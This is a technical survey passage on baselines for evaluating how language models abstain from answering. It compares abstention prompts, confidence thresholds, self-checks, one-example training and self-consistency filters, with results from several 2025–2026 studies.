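The simplest baseline for any mechanism is the same model without it. Its strength depends on how much effort the evaluator puts into it. In the weakest version, the model receives only the question. The evaluator can add a sentence to the prompt that gives the model the option to abstain, and a few more that explain how right, wrong and withheld answers are scored. The evaluator can also collect a confidence score with each answer and withhold the answers with the lowest scores. The confidence score can come from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, from a number the model states, or from a second call in which the model judges its answer.

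| Version | Access it needs | Extra work per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare model | Text output | None |
| Option to abstain | Control of the prompt | A sentence or two of input |
| Stated payoffs | Control of the prompt | A few sentences of input |
| Threshold on token probability | Token probabilities | None |
| Threshold on stated confidence | Text output | A few words of output |
| Self-check | Text output, plus token probabilities for a fine-grained score | A second, short call |

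The last three also need some questions with known answers for setting the cut-off, unless the evaluator only wants to match another system's coverage.

### The bare model and the option to abstain

Bare models are often poor at declining questions that have no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 questions. It covers six kinds of reason to abstain: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the model's information may be out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intent is unclear. One question gives a dog's prednisone dose as 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without mentioning her weight. For maths and science, the researchers deleted the context from existing problems and also kept the intact originals.

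Llama 3.1 8B judges whether each response is an abstention, and it was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. The main score is recall, the share of questions requiring abstention on which the tested model abstained. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, was generally high for the models in the study.

Model size had almost no effect on average recall across Meta's Llama 3.1 models, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Training for step-by-step reasoning made recall worse. In two reasoning models, abstention was on average 24% lower than in the models they were trained from, even in maths and science. A larger budget of reasoning tokens raised one reasoning model's accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain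 raised recall for both reasoning and non-reasoning models with little loss of precision.

A reasoning model with no abstention prompt or confidence threshold is an especially weak baseline. A mechanism that outperforms it may only be restoring caution that reasoning training suppressed, and a prompt can restore some of that caution too.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) tested a later family of small reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3, on 744 questions that came partly from AbstentionBench. Bare models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters handled 53.5%, 47.0% and 47.8% of the unanswerable questions correctly, so size still didn't help. A two-sentence instruction to answer if the given information allows it and otherwise abstain raised these figures to 69.6%, 74.8% and 78.7%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by at most 2.1 points. The weakness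 therefore persisted in a later model family, and a prompt still removed much of it, but results from small open models can't establish how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

A mechanism's apparent benefit can shrink to almost nothing against such an instruction. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a composite system that combines an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient with a gate outside the model. The gate computes

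support deficit = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

where A is the agreement among three sampled answers, P is the overlap between the responses to the original question and to a reworded one, and C is the share of the response's content words that appear in the supplied context. The gate withholds the answer if the deficit exceeds 0.55. The composite withholds it if either the gate fires or the instructed model declines.

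The main test had 50 questions. Ten came with a context that contained the answer. The other forty called for abstention, because the context lacked the answer, contained two conflicting ones, or came with pressure to answer confidently anyway. The share of correct responses, counting appropriate abstentions, was:

| Model | Bare | Instruction alone | Gate alone | Composite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
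| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 94% | 76% | 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 98% | 80% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 98% | 82% | 98% |

The composite beats the bare models by 28 to 46 points. It scores the same as the instruction alone on two models and one question out of 50 higher on the third. Always abstaining would score 80%, better than every bare model and equal to the gate on GPT-4o-mini. The composite needs about 22 model calls per question, by the paper's count.

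The instruction also made GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each withhold one of the ten answers they should have given. The composite inherited that mistake, while the gate alone withheld none of the ten. One in ten is very weak evidence about over-caution, because the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

Hintsanen's best evidence for the gate comes from a second test of 100 questions with no context, where the correct response was always to abstain. GPT-3.5-turbo followed the instruction on only 62 of them, while the gate withheld all 100. But a rule that abstains whenever the context is empty would also have scored 100%, without calling a model. With GPT-4o-mini, the instruction alone produced 100 abstentions and the composite produced 98. Because the composite withholds whenever its instructed model declines, the two missed abstentions must come from random variation between runs.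 That difference of two percentage points is as large as the composite's only lead in the main test. All three models date from 2023 and 2024, and the gate improved on the instruction only for the oldest.

A plain model may have no way to abstain on a multiple-choice test. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) made three versions of each of two sets of medical questions. One added an abstention option, one removed details essential to the answer, and one did both. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses a calibration set to decide which options to keep for each question so that the right one is included at least 90% of the time. The more options are kept, the less certain the model is.

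Adding the abstention option generally lengthened the lists far more than removing essential details did, although GPT-4.1 was among the exceptions. Part of the increase may occur because the abstention option is itself an extra candidate for the list. Abstention rose most when questions both lacked essential details and offered the option. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. If a mechanism can abstain on such a test and its baseline can't, the comparison mixes the effect of the mechanism with the effect of adding an answer option.

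### Announcing payoffs

A prompt that only allows abstention leaves out how sure the model needs to be before answering. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds this information through scores stated in the prompt, with +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also asks for a confidence score and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. If a model has probability p of being right, its average score for answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which exceeds 0.4 only when p is above 0.7. In general, with a reward α for a right answer, a penalty β for a wrong one and a reward γ for abstaining, the break-even probability is (β + γ)/(α + β). Rewarding abstention therefore has the same effect as raising the penalty for errors, the approach Kalai and colleagues took.

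Models don't follow this rule exactly. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, GPT-5 mini was right on 64.5% of the questions it chose to answer under the full prompt, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 67.8%, and Llama-3-8B on 48.5%. A model that estimated its chances accurately and applied the rule would have been right more than 70% of the time. In a sensitivity test with GPT-5 mini, raising the announced penalty from 1 to 100 moved the break-even point to 99.4%, but the error rate among given answers rose only from 41.8% to 42.5%.

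The prompt changes how often a model answers. Removing the payoffs raised GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 76% and its error rate among given answers from 36% to 43%. Removing the request for a confidence score cut coverage to 25% and the error rate to 26%. Across all the configurations tested for this model, the results fell close to a single curve, with fewer errors where the model abstained more. Much of the effect of prompt wording is therefore to move the model along a trade-off it already has. A confidence threshold can do the same, so a payoff prompt and a threshold should be compared at the same coverage.

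### Token probability and stated confidence

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. For an answer of L tokens,

average log-probability = (1/L) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(t_L)]

where p(tⱼ) is the probability of the j-th token given the question and the tokens before it. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their natural logarithms add up to −1.02 and average −0.34. Taking the exponential of the average gives 0.71, the geometric mean of the three probabilities. The exponential of the sum is 0.36, the probability of the whole answer.

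Summing token log-probabilities penalises longer answers. An answer of six tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of only 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0.9. Evaluators often use the average log-probability for this reason. Which score works better has to be tested, and both come from the same calculation.

This threshold adds no model calls, because the model computes the probabilities anyway, but researchers can't always access them. Machcha and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't expose log-probabilities for its reasoning models, and Zong and colleagues could compute the score for only one of their three main models.

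Asking the model to state its confidence works with any model that returns text. Zong and colleagues compared thresholds on stated confidence and on average token probability with their full prompt on PopQA, at matched coverage. The error rates among given answers were:

| Model | Coverage | Token probability | Stated confidence | I-CALM prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | not available | 32.3% | 35.5% |
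| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 70.6% | not available | 33.0% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 60.5% | 57.1% | 51.5% |

The prompt clearly helps Llama. For Gemini, it leads by 0.8 points, which is less than the 0.9-point margin of error on either figure. For GPT-5 mini, the plain threshold is better by about 3 points, but the prompt makes the stated confidence better calibrated, which matters if users will see it.

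In the paper's main result, the prompt improves abstention quality by 28.7% over the strongest baseline. The researchers measured quality as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. To judge the withheld answers, they had the model give its best guess after each abstention. The 28.7% is the average of an 8% fall for GPT-5 mini, a 16% rise for Gemini and a 78% rise for Llama, so it depends heavily on Llama, the weakest of the three models.

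In the same experiment, the effect of a simple prompt varied widely between models. When the researchers told the models only to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Gemini answered 70.4% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29.0% and Llama 0.2%. Gemini's error rate was 32.5%, about the same as with the full I-CALM prompt, which gave almost the same coverage. An evaluator who tries a single wording could end up with a strong baseline or a useless one, so the prompt needs tuning on separate questions like any other setting.

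### Asking the model to check its answer

The most expensive version of the plain model makes a second call. The evaluator shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probabilities of the next token being "True" or "False". The confidence score is

P(True) / [P(True) + P(False)]

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested whether a self-check call is worth making when token probabilities are already available. The tests used two multiple-choice datasets: ARC-Challenge, which has difficult questions that require reasoning and knowledge, and TruthfulQA, which has questions that many people get wrong because of misconceptions. Rather than have the models write out an answer, Phalod computed the log-probability of each option's text, both as an average and as a sum, and converted each set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1 across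 the options. The option with the highest probability became the model's answer, and that probability became the confidence score. Phalod ran the self-check on the answer with the highest average log-probability.

Here are the results for the three models that did best. In the last three columns, which give the area under the risk-coverage curve, lower is better:

| Test and model | AUROC: average | AUROC: sum | AUROC: self-check | Area: average | Area: sum | Area: self-check |
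| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC, Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.364 | 0.154 | 0.143 |
| ARC, Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.472 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| ARC, Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.427 | 0.233 | 0.275 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen-7B | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.416 | 0.266 | 0.371 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen-1.5B | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 | 0.488 | 0.508 | 0.543 |
| TruthfulQA, Phi-2 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 | 0.478 | 0.410 | 0.465 |

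On ARC-Challenge, the self-check looks much better than the average, but the average is barely better than guessing. For Qwen-7B, the self-check's AUROC is 0.33 higher than the average's but only 0.13 higher than the sum's, and the sum needs no second call. The self-check and the sum also have almost the same area under the risk-coverage curve. For the other two models, the sum has the better area, despite its lower AUROC.

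This can happen because the sum also changes which option the model picks. When Qwen-7B answers 80% of the ARC questions, 23.5% of its answers are wrong with the sum, compared with 27.1% with the self-check. The sum ranks its answers less well, but it seems to start with more right ones. Phalod didn't test an obvious stronger baseline, which would apply the self-check to the answers the sum picks.

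The extra call is most useful for a developer who needs few errors on questions like those in ARC. If Qwen-7B may get at most 10% of its answers wrong, it can answer 46.3% of the questions with the self-check, 33.4% with the sum and 0.9% with the average. But on TruthfulQA under the same limit, it can answer 0.3% with the self-check and 11.8% with the sum.

Phalod suggests that a model may notice when its reasoning is weak but miss a fluent falsehood. A model that has learned a misconception could plausibly endorse it a second time, but the two tests differ in too many ways to establish this. The smallest model, TinyLlama, had an AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA, so its self-check tended to score its wrong answers higher than its right ones. Changing the prompt to describe the task as an audit raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

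DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B did poorly with the self-check on both tests, but its ARC result is weak evidence about self-checking. The model picked the right option on only 27.8% of the ARC questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four, so scoring the text of each option evidently didn't suit it. All five models in the study were small, at 8 billion parameters or fewer, and a self-check of a long free-text answer could behave quite differently. Having another model do the checking is a separate baseline that needs its own budget.

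### Training on one example

Developers who can change a model's weights have another option that takes little compute. Li and Gu propose training the model to respond as if it had been given their two-sentence instruction, so that it no longer needs the prompt. A frozen copy of the model that receives the instruction acts as the teacher. The student, which doesn't receive it, generates 32 responses to one unanswerable question, and an update moves the student's token probabilities closer to the teacher's. The question asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call but omits the initial rate. Training stops after ten updates and uses no labels or reference answers.

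The results on the 744 test questions, in percentages handled correctly, were:

| Model | Method | Answerable | Unanswerable | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Bare | 84.7 | 53.5 | 67.7 |
| | Instruction | 82.6 | 69.6 | 75.5 |
| | Training on 1,120 examples | 85.3 | 67.1 | 75.4 |
| | Training on one example | 83.8 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Bare | 90.6 | 47.0 | 66.9 |
| | Instruction | 90.3 | 74.8 | 81.9 |
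| | Training on 1,120 examples | 90.0 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| | Training on one example | 87.1 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Bare | 92.1 | 47.8 | 68.0 |
| | Instruction | 90.0 | 78.7 | 83.9 |
| | Training on 1,120 examples | 91.5 | 79.0 | 84.7 |
| | Training on one example | 89.1 | 85.9 | 87.4 |

The larger training run shows why the comparison should include a prompt. Training Qwen3-4B on 1,120 examples gains 15.9 points over the bare model, but only 0.9 over the bare model with a two-sentence instruction. For the smallest model, the instruction works slightly better than either kind of training.

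Training on one example beats the instruction by 4.7 points on Qwen3-4B and 3.5 on Qwen3-8B. This lead depends on the mix of questions, because the trained models handle more of the unanswerable questions correctly but fewer of the answerable ones. Just over half of the test questions are unanswerable. By the table's figures, the instruction would score higher overall if that share were below about 22% for Qwen3-4B or about 11% for Qwen3-8B.

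The choice of example also matters a great deal. When Li and Gu restored the missing rate to the payphone question and trained on that version, Qwen3-4B scored 66.1%, slightly below the bare model, so the gain depends on the missing information. But training on each of six other unanswerable questions gave scores of 83.9%, 82.5%, 82.1%, 81.7%, 68.4% and 66.7%. Four of these are within about two points of the instruction's 81.9%, and the other two show little or no gain over the bare model. The paper offers a way to choose an example without labels, by measuring how far the student and teacher disagree at the start. That rule ranks the payphone question 541st out of 599, and its top choice scores 83.9%. A developer who followed it would have beaten the instruction by 2 points, not the 4.7 that the payphone question gave. The score also depends on when training stops. Qwen3-1.7B reached 80.4%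 after four updates and fell to 73.1% by the tenth.

One-example training is a reasonable required baseline for any mechanism that itself trains the model to recognise unanswerable questions, because the developer already has access to the weights and sampling 320 responses takes little compute. The example and the stopping point should come from a fixed rule or from separate questions. For mechanisms that only change the prompt, or that run on commercial models whose weights are private, the instruction is the fairer baseline. The case for requiring one-example training is also weaker when a mechanism targets factual errors, because abstentions were correct in this test when information was missing from the question, which is a different problem from the model lacking knowledge.

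### Keeping the base model fixed

Every comparison so far puts the mechanism and the baseline on the same underlying model. Results from late 2026 show how badly a comparison can go wrong otherwise. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual recall, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports a "hallucination rate", defined as

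hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it answers only partially or not at all. Selective risk divides the same number of wrong answers by the number of questions answered, so the two measures can differ greatly.

Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has the benchmark's highest accuracy (79%) and highest net score (67). The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so the model answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Since it failed to answer 21% correctly, this implies a hallucination rate of roughly 12/21, or 57%. Its selective risk is only about 13%, leaving partial answers aside. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 8%, because a model that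 can answer few questions correctly can still have a low rate if it usually abstains on the rest.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% at its high effort setting, compared with roughly 57% for Claude Fable 5.2. If a developer tested a mechanism on the Google model and used plain Claude as the baseline, the mechanism would seem to cut guessing by about 53 percentage points even if it did nothing.

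The same mistake can happen within one company's products. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on its Intelligence Index, a composite measure of model capabilities. A team that ran its baseline on the older model and its mechanism on the newer one could credit the mechanism with an improvement that came entirely from the change of model. The test also has to stay fixed. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 in October, it removed questions that had become too easy or were already public and added new ones. These changes alone lowered most models' net scores.

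The hallucination rate can rise because a mechanism makes more answers right, even when the model and test are fixed. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, so its rate is 20/40, or 50%. If retrieval lets it answer 10 of the declined questions correctly, the rate rises to 20/30, or 67%, although the model makes no new errors. Readers can see when this has happened if the evaluator publishes the counts of right, wrong, partial and declined answers.

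## Sampling several answers and withholding those that disagree

A threshold on a model's own confidence needs only one answer to each question. Self-consistency filtering puts the same question to the model several times and treats disagreement as a warning that the answer may be wrong. It works with any model that returns text, though its cost grows with the number of answers. The procedure has four steps:

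1. Draw k answers at a temperature above zero, each in a fresh conversation.
2. Put answers that mean the same into one group.
3. Calculate a score from the sizes of the groups.
4. Give the largest group's answer if the score passes a threshold, and abstain otherwise.

The simplest score is the agreement share:

agreement share = size of the largest group / k

Semantic entropy takes every group into account. If p₁, p₂, …, p_m are the shares of the samples in the m groups, then

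semantic entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_m log p_m)

This is zero when all the samples agree and log k when no two do. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides it by log k, which puts it between 0 and 1 for any number of samples.

Suppose ten samples split 7, 2 and 1 among three answers. The agreement share is 0.7. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80. Dividing by ln 10, or 2.30, gives a normalized entropy of 0.35.

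The two scores can rank questions differently. If ten samples split evenly between two answers, the agreement share is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. The even split therefore looks less certain than the 7–2–1 split by agreement share, but more certain by entropy. Both scores come from the same samples, so an evaluator can try both on the tuning questions without drawing more samples.

### Choices that decide how strong the filter is

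With few samples, the filter can sort questions into only a few levels. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) drew five answers to each of 130 prompts from four OpenAI and Anthropic models. Coverage stayed at 81.0% and accuracy at 90.5% for every entropy threshold from 0 to 0.5. The entropy of five answers is 0 when all agree and 0.5004 when they split 4–1, with no possible values in between. The paper describes the filter as insensitive to the threshold, but every threshold in that range applies the same rule, which is to answer only if all five agree.

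At a threshold of 0.6, which accepts the 4–1 splits, coverage rose to 94.2% and accuracy fell to 84.2%. By these figures, the majority answer was right in slightly under half of the 4–1 splits. If a rival mechanism covers 88% of the questions, no threshold gives this filter the same coverage. To match it, the evaluator has to draw more samples, break ties with another score such as token probability, or withhold some of the 4–1 splits at random.

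Unanimity is also a stricter test with more samples. If a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, three samples will all give that answer 34% of the time, five samples 17% and ten samples 3%. A threshold tuned for one number of samples therefore doesn't carry over to another. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), a study of code generation, notes that researchers have cut the number of samples from 25 to 10 to 5 as models have become more expensive. It found that taking more samples reduces a failure that makes confidently wrong models look better than they are.

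The temperature has to be high enough for the samples to differ, and the setting may not work as expected. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran Gemini 3 Pro through a cloud service at a temperature of 0.7, and more than 99% of the runs took identical actions. The runs varied only after Mehta also changed a second sampling parameter. With the original samples, a filter based on disagreement would almost never have abstained and would have looked useless as a baseline. Counting the distinct answers to a few questions beforehand catches this problem. In a small test on 20 questions, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made all four of Mehta's models vary more and left their accuracy almost unchanged.

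Grouping is easy for numbers and option letters once the evaluator standardises the format so that 26 and 26.00 count as one answer. For short free-form answers, a common test is two-way entailment, in which a language-inference model estimates whether each answer implies the other. *Evaluating Escalation Signals* groups two answers together only if both implications have a probability above 0.5. The system withholds good answers when the test is so strict that it separates paraphrases, and lets errors through when it is loose enough to merge different answers.

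On multiple-choice questions, samples may agree because the model favours a position in the list. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, reordered the options of 48 science questions and found that the content of gpt-4.1-mini's majority answer stayed the same across the orderings for only 35% of the questions. As a remedy, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) describes shuffling the options before each sample, so that samples agree only if the model keeps choosing the same content.

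Long answers rarely match as wholes, because two good summaries can include different details. Evaluators can instead measure how similar each pair of samples is and average the results. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, compared such scores with simpler ones on question answering, translation and summarisation. Their measure is 0 for a score that withholds answers in random order and 1 for one that withholds the worst answers first:

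| Output length in characters | Probability of the whole answer | Semantic entropy | Pairwise similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Sampling adds nothing to the probability the model already computes for the shortest outputs, but pairwise similarity between sampled answers is far better for the longest ones. Output length is correlated with the type of task, so length may not fully explain the difference. The two models were also small, with 7 and 12 billion parameters.

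These scores apply to a whole answer and don't show which part is wrong. Vashurin and colleagues point out that sampling can't score individual claims directly, because another sample may not mention the claim. An evaluator could turn each claim into a question and sample answers to it, but this would take much more computation.

### Majority voting always answers

Researchers first used self-consistency for majority voting, in which the system returns the most common of several sampled answers. Voting always returns an answer, so it can reduce errors only by making more answers right. Filtering can use the same samples, but it withholds the answer when they disagree. A baseline labeled "self-consistency" in a results table may be either method.

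Mehta compared the two on agents that search and read documents to answer questions. Each of four models attempted 200 questions ten times, and Mehta used these runs to simulate voting and filtering with three runs per question. The filter answered only if all three agreed:

| Model | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, filter | Coverage, filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
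| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting gains at most 2 points, while filtering gains 6 to 14 points for three of the models. Mehta's explanation is that an early wrong action commits an agent to a wrong path, so its errors are systematic and voting can't correct them.

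The filter raises accuracy, but it also reduces the number of right answers. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 gives about 14 fewer wrong answers with the filter and about 31 fewer right ones. Under the penalty scoring described earlier, the filter beats a single run only if a wrong answer loses more than about 2.2 points.

Gemini's runs often reached the same wrong answer through different sequences of actions. For this model, comparing the sequences works much better than comparing the answers. On the 122 questions where its ten runs followed at most two different sequences, 86.5% of its answers were right. Answering only those questions gives 61% coverage, but it requires ten runs instead of three.

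If voting is the right baseline, a simple majority vote appears to be enough. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, in 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, and found that none reliably beat a simple majority.

### A comparison with voting alone

*Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes aspect-based causal abstention (ABCA). Two copies of a model discuss which perspectives bear on a question, such as the historical or the legal. The system then samples reasoning and answers from each perspective, and abstains if the answers conflict or converge on "I don't know". One of the paper's examples is "Who is the bell ringer of Notre Dame?", to which leading models of 2025 confidently replied "Quasimodo".

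Their self-consistency baseline draws ten answers and takes a majority vote. According to their appendix, it has no other abstention rule, so it can abstain only when "I don't know" or a similar answer wins the vote. With GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, the baseline handled 50.0% of the unanswerable questions correctly, compared with 96.4% for ABCA. On answerable questions, the baseline scored 89.1% and ABCA scored 90.9%. On a set of exam questions, ABCA's lead on the unanswerable ones was much smaller, with 52.2% against the baseline's 50.4%.

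These results support the claim that ABCA handles such questions better than voting does. They can't show that its search for perspectives is a better signal for abstaining than disagreement among ten ordinary samples, because the voting baseline didn't use that disagreement. Adding a baseline that abstains when samples disagree would have taken almost no extra work, since the researchers already had the samples and needed only to group them and set a threshold. They also tested SelfCheckGPT, which applies a threshold to five samples and scored 56.0% on the unanswerable TruthfulQA questions. But in their version the model grades its own answers, so it is closer to the self-check in the previous section than to an agreement filter.

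A filter would also have detected little disagreement among the ten samples, because their temperatures ranged only from 0 to 0.45, in steps of 0.05. A full-strength filter would have sampled every answer at a higher temperature.

Even so, a filter might not have closed the gap, because a model that answers "Quasimodo" every time would pass it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), from the same research group, tested how well semantic entropy separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Average AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.60 across ten open models, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Sampling appears much better suited to catching wrong answers than to recognising questions that have no answer.

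### When agreement predicts correctness

Arana and colleagues found that answering only when all five samples agreed raised accuracy from about 81% to 90.5%, with 81% of the questions still answered. When there was any disagreement, the answer was wrong 61.6% of the time.

The AUROC of 0.963 on the 30 formatting tasks, such as listing three colours as a JSON array, is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers grouped these answers by whether they satisfied the constraint. A system that can check the constraint can withhold the answers that fail without comparing samples. Agreement was still informative on multiple-choice questions and school arithmetic, but much less so, with AUROCs of 0.656 and 0.680.

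The LM-Polygraph benchmark provides evidence for sampling on free-form questions. Vashurin and colleagues tested three models, including GPT-4o-mini, using only the text they returned. Scores that compared samples clearly beat the models' stated confidence on trivia and on questions about a passage, and had the best average across all the question-answering tasks. Stated confidence did better on multiple-choice exam questions, where answers have few ways to differ.

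Hard questions are a more difficult test. Both Ding and Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Ding measured how the error rate changes as a filter withholds the answers with the least agreement. Bahuguna didn't test abstention, but the published accuracy at each level of agreement shows what a filter would have done:

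| Study and model | Agreement required | Coverage | Error rate, voting | Error rate, filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bahuguna, Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 30% | 63% | 47% |
| Bahuguna, Llama-3-8B | 75% | 18% | 69% | 71% |
| Ding, gpt-4.1-nano | 80% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Ding, gpt-4.1-mini | 80% | 62% | 48% | 36% |
| Ding, gpt-4.1-mini, step-by-step prompt | 80% | 59% | 42% | 28% |
| Ding, gpt-4.1 | 80% | 77% | 52% | 48% |

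For Llama-3-8B, the filter does no better than abstaining at random, though that result comes from only 35 answers by a model that barely beats guessing. The gpt-4.1 result is more worrying because the model's samples agree so often. At least 80% of them matched on 77% of the questions, yet nearly half of those answers were wrong. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was slightly more accurate overall, and agreement among its samples was a better indicator of whether an answer was correct.

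Ding calls gpt-4.1 a frontier model, but by late 2026 it was well behind the leaders. A smaller check on newer models, with ten samples for each of 48 questions, gave mixed results. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time, compared with 42% overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time at that level of agreement, compared with 37% overall, so withholding its other answers would have been useful. High agreement can therefore be informative in a strong model, but an evaluator has to measure how informative it is for the model in question.

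Bahuguna's main finding is that a vote among 64 samples, compared with a single sample, lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. For example, if a model picks the right option 30% of the time and a particular wrong one 50% of the time, a vote among 64 samples will rarely pick the right one. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a great deal on a minority of questions.

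Bahuguna also tested an agreement gate, which took eight samples and, if fewer than 75% of them agreed, held a vote among 64. It was no more accurate than always voting among 64. Like the gates Sethi tested, it responded to disagreement with more computation and never abstained, so its failure isn't evidence against filtering.

For agents, a filter must also perform well enough to justify the extra runs. Mehta found that agreement among five runs predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for confidence that the agent stated after each run. But *Last Step Matters* (2026) had agents state their confidence at every step, and the final statement from a single run had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.92 across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The tasks and models differed, so these ranges don't show which method is better, but they suggest that asking for confidence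 poorly can make repeated runs look more valuable than they are.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Agreement measures how concentrated a model's answers are. If a model has learned a misconception, all ten samples may repeat it. In that case, both the agreement share and semantic entropy give the wrong answer the best possible score, and any threshold strict enough to withhold it would make the system abstain on everything.

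Althoubi describes a 2025 experiment by Tan and colleagues that separated errors repeated in all fifteen samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the repeated ones. The low figure follows almost directly from the definition of repeated errors, so their frequency matters more. In Arana and colleagues' test, 40 of the 101 errors were unanimous, so even the strictest filter with five samples had an error rate of 9.5%. Mehta classed 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors as consistent but only 25% of Llama's. Bahuguna cites a test of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, in which 60% of the errors came with at least 80% agreement across rewordings of the question.

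Step-by-step reasoning can make errors more consistent. Althoubi used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with or without reasoning from the same weights, and drew eight answers to each problem in each mode. Althoubi then measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model on a set of maths problems. A filter that withholds answers when samples disagree depends on wrong answers differing from one another, so it should have more difficulty catching the errors that remain after reasoning.

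But reasoning also leaves fewer errors to catch. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Althoubi studied voting, not abstention, so the net effect on a filter is unknown.

Samples from a different model can expose an error that the first model repeats only if the second model doesn't make the same mistake. In Ding's data, gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got 15 of the science questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. That is about twice the agreement expected by chance, given how often each model picked each option when it was wrong, although a few of the questions may have faulty answer keys.

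## Separate verifiers and trained abstention classifiers

In the verifier baseline, a second model checks the first model's answer instead of producing its own. It reads the question and the answer and scores how likely the answer is to be right, and the system withholds answers with low scores. The score can be the probability that the verifier assigns to "Yes" at the end of its check, or the share of several checks in which it approves the answer. Unlike a sampling filter, a verifier can reject a wrong answer that the first model gives every time.

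Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure the benefit as

verifier gain = share of approved answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Verifier gain was designed for systems that resample until the verifier approves an answer. For a system that abstains when the verifier disapproves, it equals the fall in selective risk.

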